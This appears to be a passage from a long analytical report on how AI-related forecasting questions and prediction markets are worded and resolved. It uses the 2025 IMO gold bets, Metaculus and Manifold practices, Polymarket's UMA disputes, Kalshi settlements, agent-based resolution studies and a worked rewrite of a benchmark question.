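| Time allowed | 4.5 hours a day | 4.5 hours a session | no fixed limit, but several days may be unfair | no rule |
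| Compute | no cap within the time limit | unlimited within the time limit | no fixed limit | no rule |
| Internet | no rule | not allowed | no rule | no rule |
| Safeguard against seeing the problems | AI built before the contest | no access to the problems before the test | AI written and trained before the contest | no rule, but the sources have their own |
| Deadline | end of 2025 | 20 August 2025 | none | end of 2025 |
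| Whose word counts | Christiano or Yudkowsky | reliable publications | a neutral party, otherwise van Doorn | IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize |
| Outcome for 2025 | apparently Yes | Yes, if jack followed the rules | Yes | almost certainly No |

The bet market's price was 45% on 12 July 2025 and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Both companies' results satisfy Christiano's rules if their accounts are accurate. Both announced their scores within a week of the contest, reported that they had kept to the time limit, and had defensible marks. A trader who had bet on gold later reported a profit of 106 mana and a place in the market's final ranking, which suggests that the market resolved Yes.

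A Yes should mean that Christiano or Yudkowsky had acknowledged the success, but it is less clear whether Christiano formally conceded. Yudkowsky won on the forecast about gold. Mowshowitz thought the bet's outcome wasn't entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6. However, solving the hardest problem was a separate forecast, with a probability of 4%.

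Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, written by a user called jack, required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results well before that deadline and said their systems had kept to the time limit, so the question should have resolved Yes. The question's lack of a compute limit may have been important. Mowshowitz was 80% confident that the run had cost more than $1 million, which would far exceed the limit under a rule like the AI Digest's that caps costs at human wages.

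Before the contest, traders had complained that jack's rules didn't require the developer to finish the system in advance, so a company could adjust it between attempts. Jack replied that nobody outside the company could check this unless the model was open. He wanted a result like DeepMind's 2024 announcement to count if it met the time limit, and he knew of no verification rule that would allow this while preventing adjustments between attempts. His compromise was the one-month deadline, which gave companies time to publish but left little time for the solutions to get into a model's training data.

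**Van Doorn's market** resolved Yes for 2025, the first year the leading systems kept to the students' time limit. Because its title includes "or higher", a gold score also counts as bronze. One trader had thought "or higher" referred to later years, so that a success in 2024 would settle all the years after it. Van Doorn explained that each year resolves independently.

Polymarket's question, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, had a trading volume of about $1 million. It would resolve Yes if either of two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The AIMO Prize, a fund set up by the trading firm XTX Markets, reserves its main award for a publicly shared model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used unreleased models, so neither could meet the open-source conditions.

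The case for No is stronger, because the rules name the challenge and the prize as the resolution source, and a company's announcement comes from neither. A trader holding Yes could argue that the first sentence of the rules requires only that "any AI gets a gold medal", so winning the challenge or the prize is just one way to get a Yes.

The prices support a resolution of No. Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades, lists the last Yes shares at around 0.1 cents and the last No shares at 99.9 cents. After July, Polymarket also seems to have treated the event as yet to happen. Its question *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition* covered 19 September to the end of 2025 and listed an AI gold medal among the events that could decide it.

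### Why were the money markets so much lower?

Some months before the contest, a trader on jack's market said that real-money markets put the chance of an AI winning gold at about 30%, while Manifold put it at about 70%. Another trader suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* fits this explanation. A Yes share cost 30 cents, and the rules required verification from the "IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets". If "and" means both had to confirm the result, Kalshi's standard was even stricter than Polymarket's, which needed only one of its two sources.

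Suppose traders everywhere agreed on a 70% chance that some AI would reach a gold score. A price of 30% would then make sense if they thought there was a 43% chance (30/70) that the named bodies would recognise it. In hindsight, even 43% was too high, because the leading companies had given little sign that they would release their best systems before the contest.

The gap probably had other causes too. Manifold's traders risk only play money, and people on different sites may have disagreed about AI. Many traders may also have missed the open-source condition, because neither Kalshi's summary nor Polymarket's rules mention it. Traders had to look up the conditions of the challenge and the prize to find it.

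Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a system that at least some people outside the company could already use. Its author, Lovre, resolved it No on 29 July, eight days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which had no such requirement, had resolved Yes for the Mathematical Olympiad by 22 July.

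Lovre's decision required judgment. A group of researchers had reported that the already public Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems with a more elaborate procedure, and a trader asked why this didn't count. Lovre objected that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. As an extreme example, Lovre described a prompt that contained all six solutions and asked the model to repeat them. Once the solutions are public, people can also steer a model towards them without meaning to.

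Lovre relied instead on MathArena, an independent project that tested public models on the same problems. According to Scientific American, none of the models MathArena tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a single completely correct solution. Lovre also offered to admit the decision was wrong and pay Yes traders twice what they would have won if a prompt written for the 2025 problems got the same public models to gold, or close to it, on the 2026 problems.

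Formal proofs could have produced another disagreement. The start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs of five of the 2025 problems. Scientific American reports that the systems that used Lean needed specially written versions of the questions and took days to answer them. Harmonic's proofs are easier to verify than OpenAI's, but they would fail the time limit in both jack's and Christiano's rules.

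### Perfect scores in 2026

Polymarket opened a new question, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, in November 2025 with the same two resolution sources. According to a background summary in a copy of the question from 23 August 2026, AI results were much better than the year before. The summary lists scores of 42 out of 42 on the July problems for Huawei's Celia and for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. IMO graders are said to have verified both scores, with no human intervention after the problems were released. The summary also lists scores of 42 in independent tests for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

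The summary cites no sources and seems to be machine-written, so its claim of official grading needs support from the IMO or the companies. If it is accurate, both systems solved every problem and did better than any system in 2025. They would have a strong case under rules like jack's if they had also kept to the students' time limit, which the summary doesn't mention.

Yet Polymarket's traders had become much less confident. Struct shows Yes shares selling for 82 cents on 12 June, a month before the contest. In the August copy, the main display gives a 15% chance, although another part of the page gives 22%. Traders may have expected in June that a gold-level score would be enough, and realised after the contest that neither source had declared a winner. The market's total volume was also only about $10,000 by August, so a few traders could have moved the price a long way.

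The summary instead explains the low price by noting that no AI had formally entered the contest, which admits only school students under 20. If Polymarket required formal entry, the question could never resolve Yes, and even a price of 15% would be far too high. But the rules don't mention entry, and the AIMO Prize exists to reward AI systems. A Yes therefore remains possible if the prize's organisers or the IMO Grand Challenge recognise a winner by 31 December 2026. That recognition depends less on whether Huawei or Xiaohongshu scored 42 than on whether they had shared their models in time.

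## Who decides an unclear case?

Even careful criteria leave some cases unclear, and the outcome then depends on who decides. That may be a platform's staff, the question's author, token holders or a panel of experts. Researchers have also begun to test AI agents in this role.

### Metaculus

Metaculus doesn't let question writers make themselves or other users the final judge. According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, staff also reject questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. A question with a wage cap like the AI Digest's would probably fail this test.

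If a forecaster finds a gap while a question is open, the administrators can add a clarification. They are most willing to do this when the question is new, its criteria contradict each other, or the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning much. A late clarification can hurt people who reasonably based their forecasts on a different reading. Anyone who first complains after the question has closed needs stronger evidence.

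Metaculus administrators follow the written text of a question as closely as they reasonably can when they resolve it. If a named source has disappeared or become inadequate, they look for a functionally equivalent one, unless the criteria rule that out. If the case is still unclear, they resolve the question as ambiguous when the problem is with the facts, such as conflicting reports about whether a model reached a score. They annul it when the problem is with the question itself, such as criteria that depend on an assumption that turned out to be false.

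Metaculus may also annul a question that has no realistic way to resolve No. Suppose a question resolves Yes if someone proves that a developer trained on a benchmark's answers, but nobody could prove that the developer didn't. Realistically, the question can then only resolve Yes or be annulled. Since annulled questions aren't scored, forecasters have an incentive to enter 99% even if proof is very unlikely to appear.

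The administrators can change a resolution if they later find it was wrong given the information available at the time. For questions that might be among the top 1% by impact, Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, which can be a single person. The council picks the outcome that best fits the question and its criteria, which makes an ambiguous resolution less likely.

### Three AI questions that Metaculus annulled

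Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether they could place such an order through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. The question opened on 10 January 2025 and attracted 1,298 forecasters, who gave it a 75% chance. Metaculus annulled it on 30 January, eleven months before it was due to close.

The annulment implies that the question was flawed, and some cases would have been hard to judge. For example, an AI agent might fill a basket on a delivery company's website but leave the user to log in and pay, or it might be available only to people on an expensive plan. Whatever the reason for the annulment, nobody can count the 75% as a good or bad forecast.

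A question by RyanBeck (2023) probably failed because of a false assumption. It asked when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would release an AI model or a new feature for an existing one. The question opened on 21 November 2023, days after both men had left OpenAI, and Metaculus annulled it on 29 November, after they had returned. RyanBeck may have assumed that they would build something elsewhere, in which case their return made the question pointless.

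Metaculus also annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about forecasting on Metaculus itself, after 185 people had predicted a date. Their combined forecast was August 2032. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

### Manifold

On Manifold, a trader who notices a gap in the rules normally asks the question's author in the comments. The author's answer becomes part of the rules, and Manifold's software may add an AI-written summary of it to the question's description. The summary helps traders who don't read the comments, but it can make a casual remark look like a formal rule, so the author needs to check it. The author resolves the question, and Manifold's moderators can overrule a resolution they consider wrong.

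In the discussion on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader describes the site's norm as "caveat emptor", or buyer beware. Under this norm, traders should ask before they buy, and can't expect a refund if they notice an ambiguity afterwards. But if the market's author confirms a trader's unusual reading, everyone else can see the answer and may buy first. Another trader's solution is to place a first bet before asking and accept the loss if the reading is wrong.

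Authors can also resolve a question to a percentage. Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares for 30 mana. A Yes resolution pays 100 mana, a 60% resolution pays 60, and N/A returns the 30. A percentage lets an author express uncertainty without cancelling everyone's bets, but traders then have to predict the author's opinion.

Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* lets its author decide an unclear case. If no AI system had beaten the community by the deadline and no late test had shown that AI fell short, the question would resolve to the author's own probability that an existing model could be adapted to do it with four months of one engineer's time. This keeps the question about ability even if nobody runs the experiment. The author also promised not to trade, which matters a lot when one person's opinion sets the payout.

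### Polymarket

Polymarket decides outcomes through UMA, a third-party oracle (a service that supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain). Someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless another person puts up a deposit and challenges it before a deadline. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they hold. Voters in the minority pay a penalty.

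A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of the site's contracts lead to a vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. Those few can involve very large sums. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes one that depended on whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent" peace.

Another dispute concerned a market on whether the company Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June, and this kind of delay could easily affect AI questions too. Traders disputed two proposals to resolve the market as No, and the case went to a vote with the options No, Yes and "too early" (Crypto Valley Journal, *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, 2026).

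Polymarket had meanwhile added a note to the market's page that ruled out confirmations made after the deadline. Frances, in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*, reports that several traders accused the company of changing the rules midway. The price of a Yes share fell below one cent. The traders' complaint seems fair, because the question was about a sale, which happened in time. A similar note could change the answer to a benchmark question from Yes to No if the operator confirmed a score just after the deadline.

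The note also shows that Polymarket can influence a decision it has formally handed to others. Its terms of use disclaim responsibility for resolution disputes, but voters are likely to give the company's interpretation a lot of weight.

There is better evidence that some voters have conflicts of interest. A Wall Street Journal analysis, which Mint carried in May 2026, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open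 to manipulation.

Having a stake doesn't prove that a voter was dishonest. But the penalty for minority votes is a weak safeguard when a few wallets dominate. Suppose a small holder believes that Yes is correct but expects the largest wallets to vote No. Voting honestly would then cost the small holder money, while a large holder with a bet on No would face little risk of a penalty.

### Kalshi and the Cardi B contracts

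Kalshi writes the rules for each contract and decides disputes itself. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket reached different decisions about whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show. According to the law firm Steptoe, people had traded more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about the show's performers and more than $10 million on Polymarket's.

Cardi B appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's show, where she danced and mouthed the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket resolved its contract as Yes because she had appeared live and in person. Kalshi's more specific rules excluded people who danced or appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument. This seems to favour No, but the rules made the outcome depend on whether she had sung, and nobody could be sure of that from the broadcast.

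Kalshi then used a rule that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its other rules don't address. It froze trading and paid holders the last traded price, which was 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes. The table compares this payout with the alternatives for two imaginary traders.

| Decision | 100 Yes contracts bought for $40 | 100 No contracts bought for $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $100 | $0 |
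| No | $0 | $100 |
| Kalshi's last price | $26 | $74 |
| Refund | $40 | $60 |

In this example, the Yes trader loses $14 and the No trader gains $14, so Kalshi's settlement wasn't neutral. It was also somewhat circular, because the price when Kalshi froze trading presumably reflected what traders expected Kalshi to decide, and Kalshi then used that price as its decision. A refund would have avoided this, though refunds are harder to arrange when contracts have been traded many times at different prices.

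One trader who had bet on Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of these markets, and asked for about $3,700. The regulator distanced itself from the dispute and said that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks. A trader who disagrees with Kalshi's interpretation therefore can't count on the regulator to overrule it.

People who bet privately have no platform to decide unclear cases. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sells" or even "a restaurant". An arbiter eventually settled the dispute and made the terms more precise.

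### What if experts vote on the answer?

Some questions are too broad for any benchmark to settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the answer to a question about artificial general intelligence depends on whether most of the expert panel agree that it exists. The institute defines the term, but the panelists judge whether any system meets the definition.

The main advantage is that the question can still be resolved after the technology changes. Its author doesn't have to guess decades in advance which tests will still exist, and the experts can consider evidence the author never imagined. A large panel also reduces the influence of any one person's eccentric view or financial interest.

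The disadvantage is that the question becomes one about expert opinion. If most of the panel is slow to accept that artificial general intelligence has arrived, a forecaster who recognises it early will be marked wrong. The result also can't show whether experts in general judge AI correctly, because their judgement is the standard. Panelists are both forecasters and voters, so someone who has predicted an early date has a reason to vote Yes early. A few votes can also decide the result. If 156 of 300 experts say that artificial general intelligence exists, the question resolves Yes, but if six of them change their minds, there is no majority.

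Forecasts of a vote are also easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues asked panelists how the panel would vote in December 2030 on whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may also be certain that it won't win the vote.

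### Can AI agents resolve questions?

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system that writes and resolves questions. They gave AI agents 2,500 starting texts, mostly news articles. The agents searched the web, proposed up to seven questions for each text and added precise resolution criteria. Other agents then checked each of the 14,073 questions for quality and ambiguity, and judged whether an AI agent could resolve it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, with outcomes due by the end of 2025.

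In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched the answer to each question. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed. An expert forecaster separately resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors by the system, which had answered two questions incorrectly and failed to annul two others. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

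That is a good result for routine questions. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI, so automation could save a lot of work. But a resolver who always answered No would have been right on about 71% of the 1,499 questions.

The result is much less reassuring about unclear cases. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should be annulled, but the system annulled only one of them. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions on their own, partly because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. On a question about grants listed on a US government website, the Claude agent sometimes looked up archived copies of the page from the right period, while Gemini relied on the current page and its "last updated" date.

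The agents also had trouble with search forms, pages that load more content after a click, and long PDFs. Some AI leaderboards could cause similar problems. Confirming that an event didn't happen can be even harder, because a lack of search results proves little when few people would have reported the event.

The test also left out most of the cases that cause disputes. It included only questions that an agent had rated as very certain to be resolvable by AI, and none of the 12 main topics was AI or mathematics. Nobody had money at stake in the outcomes, so nobody had a reason to publish misleading pages or hide instructions to the agents in them. Because the test used a single expert as the standard, it couldn't measure how often experts would disagree with each other.

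Forecasters on Metaculus still expect the site to use such systems. Metaculus (2023) opened a question about when AI would resolve its yes-or-no questions. That question has resolved No for 2025, but one copy shows a 70% chance for 2030.

### Discretion or the literal text?

A resolver with discretion can keep a question close to its purpose when circumstances change, as the AI Digest's organisers did when they judged GPT-5.2 against a risk scale that OpenAI had abandoned. A strictly literal resolver can reach an answer from which readers learn little about AI. For example, the price in Polymarket's Olympiad market implied that no AI had won gold.

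Literal reading better protects traders who study the rules. They can't know what a resolver will later consider the spirit of the question, but they can read the text and decide what a share is worth. Metaculus keeps to the text for the same reason, even when a looser reading might be more satisfying. If two people read a question carefully and reach different reasonable conclusions, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own.

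Precise text takes effort to write, however. In *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant agrees that the average Manifold question is far too vague, but argues that many people wouldn't bother to ask questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. An honest author's judgement may be good enough for a small play-money market, but it is a poor basis for resolving a market worth millions of dollars.

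The timing of a decision matters as much as the amount of discretion. If a resolver explains an unclear rule on the first day, traders can adjust before much money is at stake. An explanation given after the event determines which traders win. The resolver should then normally follow the text, even if the answer is unpopular, and cancel the question (resolve it N/A) if the text supports both sides about equally. Losing traders will often ask for N/A because they prefer a refund to a loss, so their requests are weak evidence that the question was unclear.

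Discretion is also less trustworthy when the person deciding has a stake in the outcome. Manifold question authors and UMA voters may hold shares in the questions they decide. Kalshi isn't betting against its customers, but it has a business interest in avoiding complaints, which could make a split payment attractive even when one side has the better argument. Metaculus's staff have no market position to protect, though their decisions can still affect who wins tournament prizes. A promise not to trade, like the one the Manifold question's author made, easily removes the most obvious conflict. UMA has no such rule, so its token holders can vote on questions they have bet on.

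## How much does the wording change a forecast, and how can it be made clearer?

When a question's rules are unclear, forecasters have to predict both what AI will do and how the resolver will read the rules. A single probability combines the two, so comparing people's forecasts doesn't reliably show how much they disagree about AI.

### Two uncertainties in one probability

Suppose the criteria have several possible readings. Let w_i be the chance that the resolver adopts reading i, and p_i the chance of Yes under that reading. If the readings cover every possibility, the weights add up to 1 and

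P(Yes) = Σ w_i p_i

For example, a question might ask whether an AI will score 90% on a benchmark without specifying who has to report the score. A forecaster gives Yes an 80% chance if self-reported scores count, and a 30% chance if only the benchmark operator's scores do. If the forecaster is 90% sure that self-reported scores count, the overall forecast is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the forecaster is only 10% sure, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, which is 40 percentage points lower even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed.

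The wording matters only if the readings lead to different outcomes. In this example, a score that the operator confirms would count under both readings. The forecaster therefore sees a 30% chance that the question resolves Yes under both, a 20% chance that it resolves No under both, and a 50% chance that a developer claims 90% but the operator doesn't confirm it. The resolver's choice of reading decides the question only in that last case, so it can't move the forecast by more than 50 percentage points. If the two forecasts had been 62% and 58%, the limit would have been four points.

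A commenter on a 2026 forecasting contest gave estimates from about 80% to 5% for the same question, depending on what counted as an "AI created song". The commenter wondered whether it could be a song that people composed and an AI sang, one with lyrics that an AI drafted and people edited, or one that used a few AI-generated instrument loops. Another reader replied that the criteria were on the question's page. This is only one person's remark, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on details missing from a question's title.

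In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared more than 100,000 events across ten platforms and found that prices for equivalent questions differed by 2–4% on average. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of trading across platforms. Play-money and real-money markets on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad differed by about 40 points, so differences in the rules are a much more likely explanation there.

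Markets with similar titles can also have different rules. Gebele and Matthes found that Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport. Some rules don't name a source. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether a version of Claude Opus 4.6 would be the "top-ranked AI model" on 30 April 2026. The rule didn't specify a leaderboard, so the researchers excluded the market from their test of a betting strategy.

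Even after a question resolves, it can be hard to tell whether a forecaster misjudged the event or how the resolution criteria would be applied. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market about Iran in which the price of Yes fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation didn't meet the criteria. They were wrong about the resolution, and one statistical method classified those who had bought No as unskilled, although they had responded sensibly to public information about an ambiguous rule. The paper reports no known test that separates this kind of mistake from a mistake about the event.

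### How annulments affect a track record

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes is 1 and No is 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the question resolves Yes and 0.6² = 0.36 if it resolves No. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. If the platform annuls the question, the forecast gets no score.

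Because annulled questions don't count, the best forecast is the chance of Yes given that the question isn't annulled. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example expects the platform to annul the question if the two readings disagree. That leaves a 30% chance of Yes and a 20% chance of No, so the best forecast is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Anyone who took 60% as the chance that AI would reach the score would be wrong under either reading.

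Annulments can also bias a track record. Suppose someone forecasts 60% on each of 100 questions, and 60 of them would resolve Yes. Suppose also that the platform annuls eight of the 100, since Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

| Annulled questions | Average Brier score | Share of scored questions that resolve Yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 60% |
| Eight that would have resolved No | 0.230 | 65% |
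| Eight that would have resolved Yes | 0.247 | 57% |

The same forecasts look too cautious in the second row and too confident in the third. The two scores differ by 0.017, slightly more than the gap Bosse and colleagues found between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149). If the annulments were spread evenly across both outcomes, they would have little effect.

When there are few questions, the decision on how to resolve one of them can change the average score much more. In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median forecasts of 60% and 65% for OpenAI's cybersecurity and autonomy ratings have an average Brier score of 0.14. The organisers' late decision to resolve the chemical and biological question as Yes adds a forecast of 30%, which scores 0.49 and raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. The survey's own leaderboard uses a different score, but the decision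 would affect any measure of accuracy.

AI questions are probably more likely to be annulled when something unexpected happens, such as a company abandoning its rating scale. If so, the remaining questions overrepresent cases in which events stayed close to what the question writer imagined. A forecaster's record on them may be a poor measure of how well they anticipate surprises.

### How accurate were the forecasts in the 2025 survey?

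The AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They could skip questions, and some also gave 80% intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Epoch AI reports these results for the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Final figure | Error | Intervals containing the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
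| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 76.5% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the final figure, almost exactly the share that should have. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because everyone forecast the same five outcomes. Only about 130 to 150 people gave a valid interval for each benchmark. It is unclear whether the OSWorld percentage reflects the later correction to the final score.

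The FrontierMath median forecast was accurate partly by luck. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 were much too low and later ones were somewhat too high, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The median's 0.7-point error is also much smaller than the six-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3, so the same forecasts might have looked less accurate if the survey had accepted developers' scores. On OSWorld, the 6.3-point correction to the score doubled the median forecast's error.

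Forecasts can depend on a question's background information as well as its criteria. The survey materials gave the best Cybench score at the time as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points over the stated 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

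Misreading seems to explain much less of the survey's largest error. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the final figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year instead, which is lower than annualised revenue when revenue is rising quickly. Epoch checked the 33 written rationales and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were vague. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date. But even if respondents had started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating how fast revenue would grow.

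### Which questions end in disputes?

The best large-scale evidence on wording comes from Polymarket. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) examined 529,408 markets with a record of whether anyone had formally challenged the outcome. People challenged 1,634 of them, or 0.31%. To allow for differences in subject matter, the study matched each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of resolution source.

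Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a market's text was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so four grades would more than double the odds. In a separate comparison that adjusted for topic and date, markets where the researchers' software could not identify a source had about five times the odds of a dispute as markets that used an automatic data feed.

Markets with at least one clause about an edge case, such as a postponement or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among these markets, however, those that covered more edge cases had much lower odds. Mahrous suggests that question writers add these clauses when they already expect trouble. If so, the presence of a clause is a sign of a risky question, and covering more edge cases may reduce the risk.

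These are associations, so simplifying a question's text wouldn't necessarily prevent a dispute. Most of the markets in the full sample were about cryptocurrency, finance or sport, so the figures may not apply to AI benchmarks. The text is also a poor predictor of whether a particular market will be disputed. Even among the 5% of markets that looked riskiest, only about 1.7% ended in a dispute.

Checking a question before it opens catches only some problems. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that an AI reviewer had given the top rating for clarity, yet human experts rejected 8.1% of a sample as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Their expert resolver annulled three questions, all of which lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures.

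### Rewriting a bare question

Metaculus recommends the "clairvoyance test", which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question needs more work if someone who can see the future still couldn't say whether the answer is Yes. One question that fails, according to Metaculus, is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it is unclear how to identify such a goal.

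"Will an AI score 90% on benchmark B by the end of 2027?" also fails, although it looks much more precise. If a developer reported 92% in December 2027 and the operator measured 88% a month later, a clairvoyant who foresaw both results might still not know the answer.

Before rewriting the question, its author has to decide what it is for. If the author wants to know whether AI can solve the benchmark's problems without help and at a moderate cost, the first column of the table gives a full set of criteria.

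| Clause | Reading it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| This question resolves Yes if the operator of benchmark B measures a score of at least 90.0%, before rounding, | A developer's own score counts, or 89.7% counts because it rounds to 90% | A system that the operator never tests can't count |
| for any AI system, including one that combines several models or uses software tools, | Only a single model counts | A Yes may owe more to the scaffold than to the model |
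| on all the private problems in the version dated 1 January 2027, with any later corrections and removals but no added problems. | A subset or a new tier counts, or a correction creates a different benchmark | Corrections can raise scores without any progress in AI |
| Nobody may help the system after it receives a problem. | A person may give hints or choose the best answer | Even trivial human help disqualifies a score |
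| It must give one answer per problem, and only its first complete run counts. | Pass@k or the best of several runs counts | A good system may miss the threshold through bad luck |
| It may spend at most $100 per problem at the developer's published prices. | Any budget is allowed | A price cut can make the same system eligible |
| Answers that it gets by exploiting the grader or finding the answer key count as wrong. | A high score counts however the system got it | Someone has to inspect the runs, and may miss some cheating |
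| The developer must have announced the tested version by 31 December 2027 (UTC), and the operator must publish the score by 31 March 2028. | The test or its publication has to fall within 2027 | Forecasters wait three more months |
| If the operator stops testing new systems before 2028 and no score has qualified, the platform annuls the question. Otherwise, it resolves No without a qualifying score. | A lack of testing counts as a failure by AI | A year of forecasts may go unscored |

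The first clause probably has the largest effect. With the earlier figures, it gives the strict reading a weight of 1, so the forecast becomes 30%. This makes the forecast easier to interpret, but not a better estimate of whether AI can "really" score 90%. An author who cares about what developers can achieve with their own scaffolds should choose the other reading, even though its scores are harder to verify.

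A question that names a source can also leave unclear whether it is about the true answer or what the source reports. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* defaults to the true answer unless the question writer stresses otherwise. If the operator published 91% because of a software fault and the correct figure was 87%, a resolver using that default would look for the correct figure. The word "measures" in the draft could support either reading, so the writer should add whether a later correction by the operator changes the outcome.

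The AI Digest's 2026 survey leaves late tests to the resolver's judgement instead of setting a fixed date. Under the rules that Manifold reproduces, the resolver may include a system released in 2026 but tested after the end of the year if the delay gave it no unfair advantage. For example, its scaffold should have been available in 2026. This is more flexible than a 31 March cut-off, but forecasters can't know in advance how long the resolver will wait.

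The spending limit is the easiest clause to drop. An author can ask a few forecasters for one probability with the limit and one without it. If the answers are 30% and 32%, the clause adds too little information to justify the extra work. Metaculus's checklist similarly recommends removing a complicating detail if it doesn't make the question more insightful.

Resolving the question still takes some judgement, because it can be unclear what counts as "help" or "exploiting the grader". The question's author should therefore choose a platform whose staff resolve questions, or name a resolver where the platform allows it. It can be awkward for a resolver to forecast on the same questions, even without money at stake. AI Futures Project reports that Eli Lifland agreed to remain anonymous on the 2025 survey's leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring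 method.

### One strict question, several questions or worked examples

A single strict question is the simplest to score, and all the forecasters answer the same thing, but it can become too narrow. The draft question could resolve No because the operator chose not to test the best system, and the forecast wouldn't show how much of the doubt came from that possibility.

An author can instead publish a family of questions that differ in one condition. These forecasts are invented to show how such a family works:

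| Version | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The draft above | 30% |
| Developers' own scores also count | 80% |
| No spending limit | 32% |
| Eight answers per problem | 45% |

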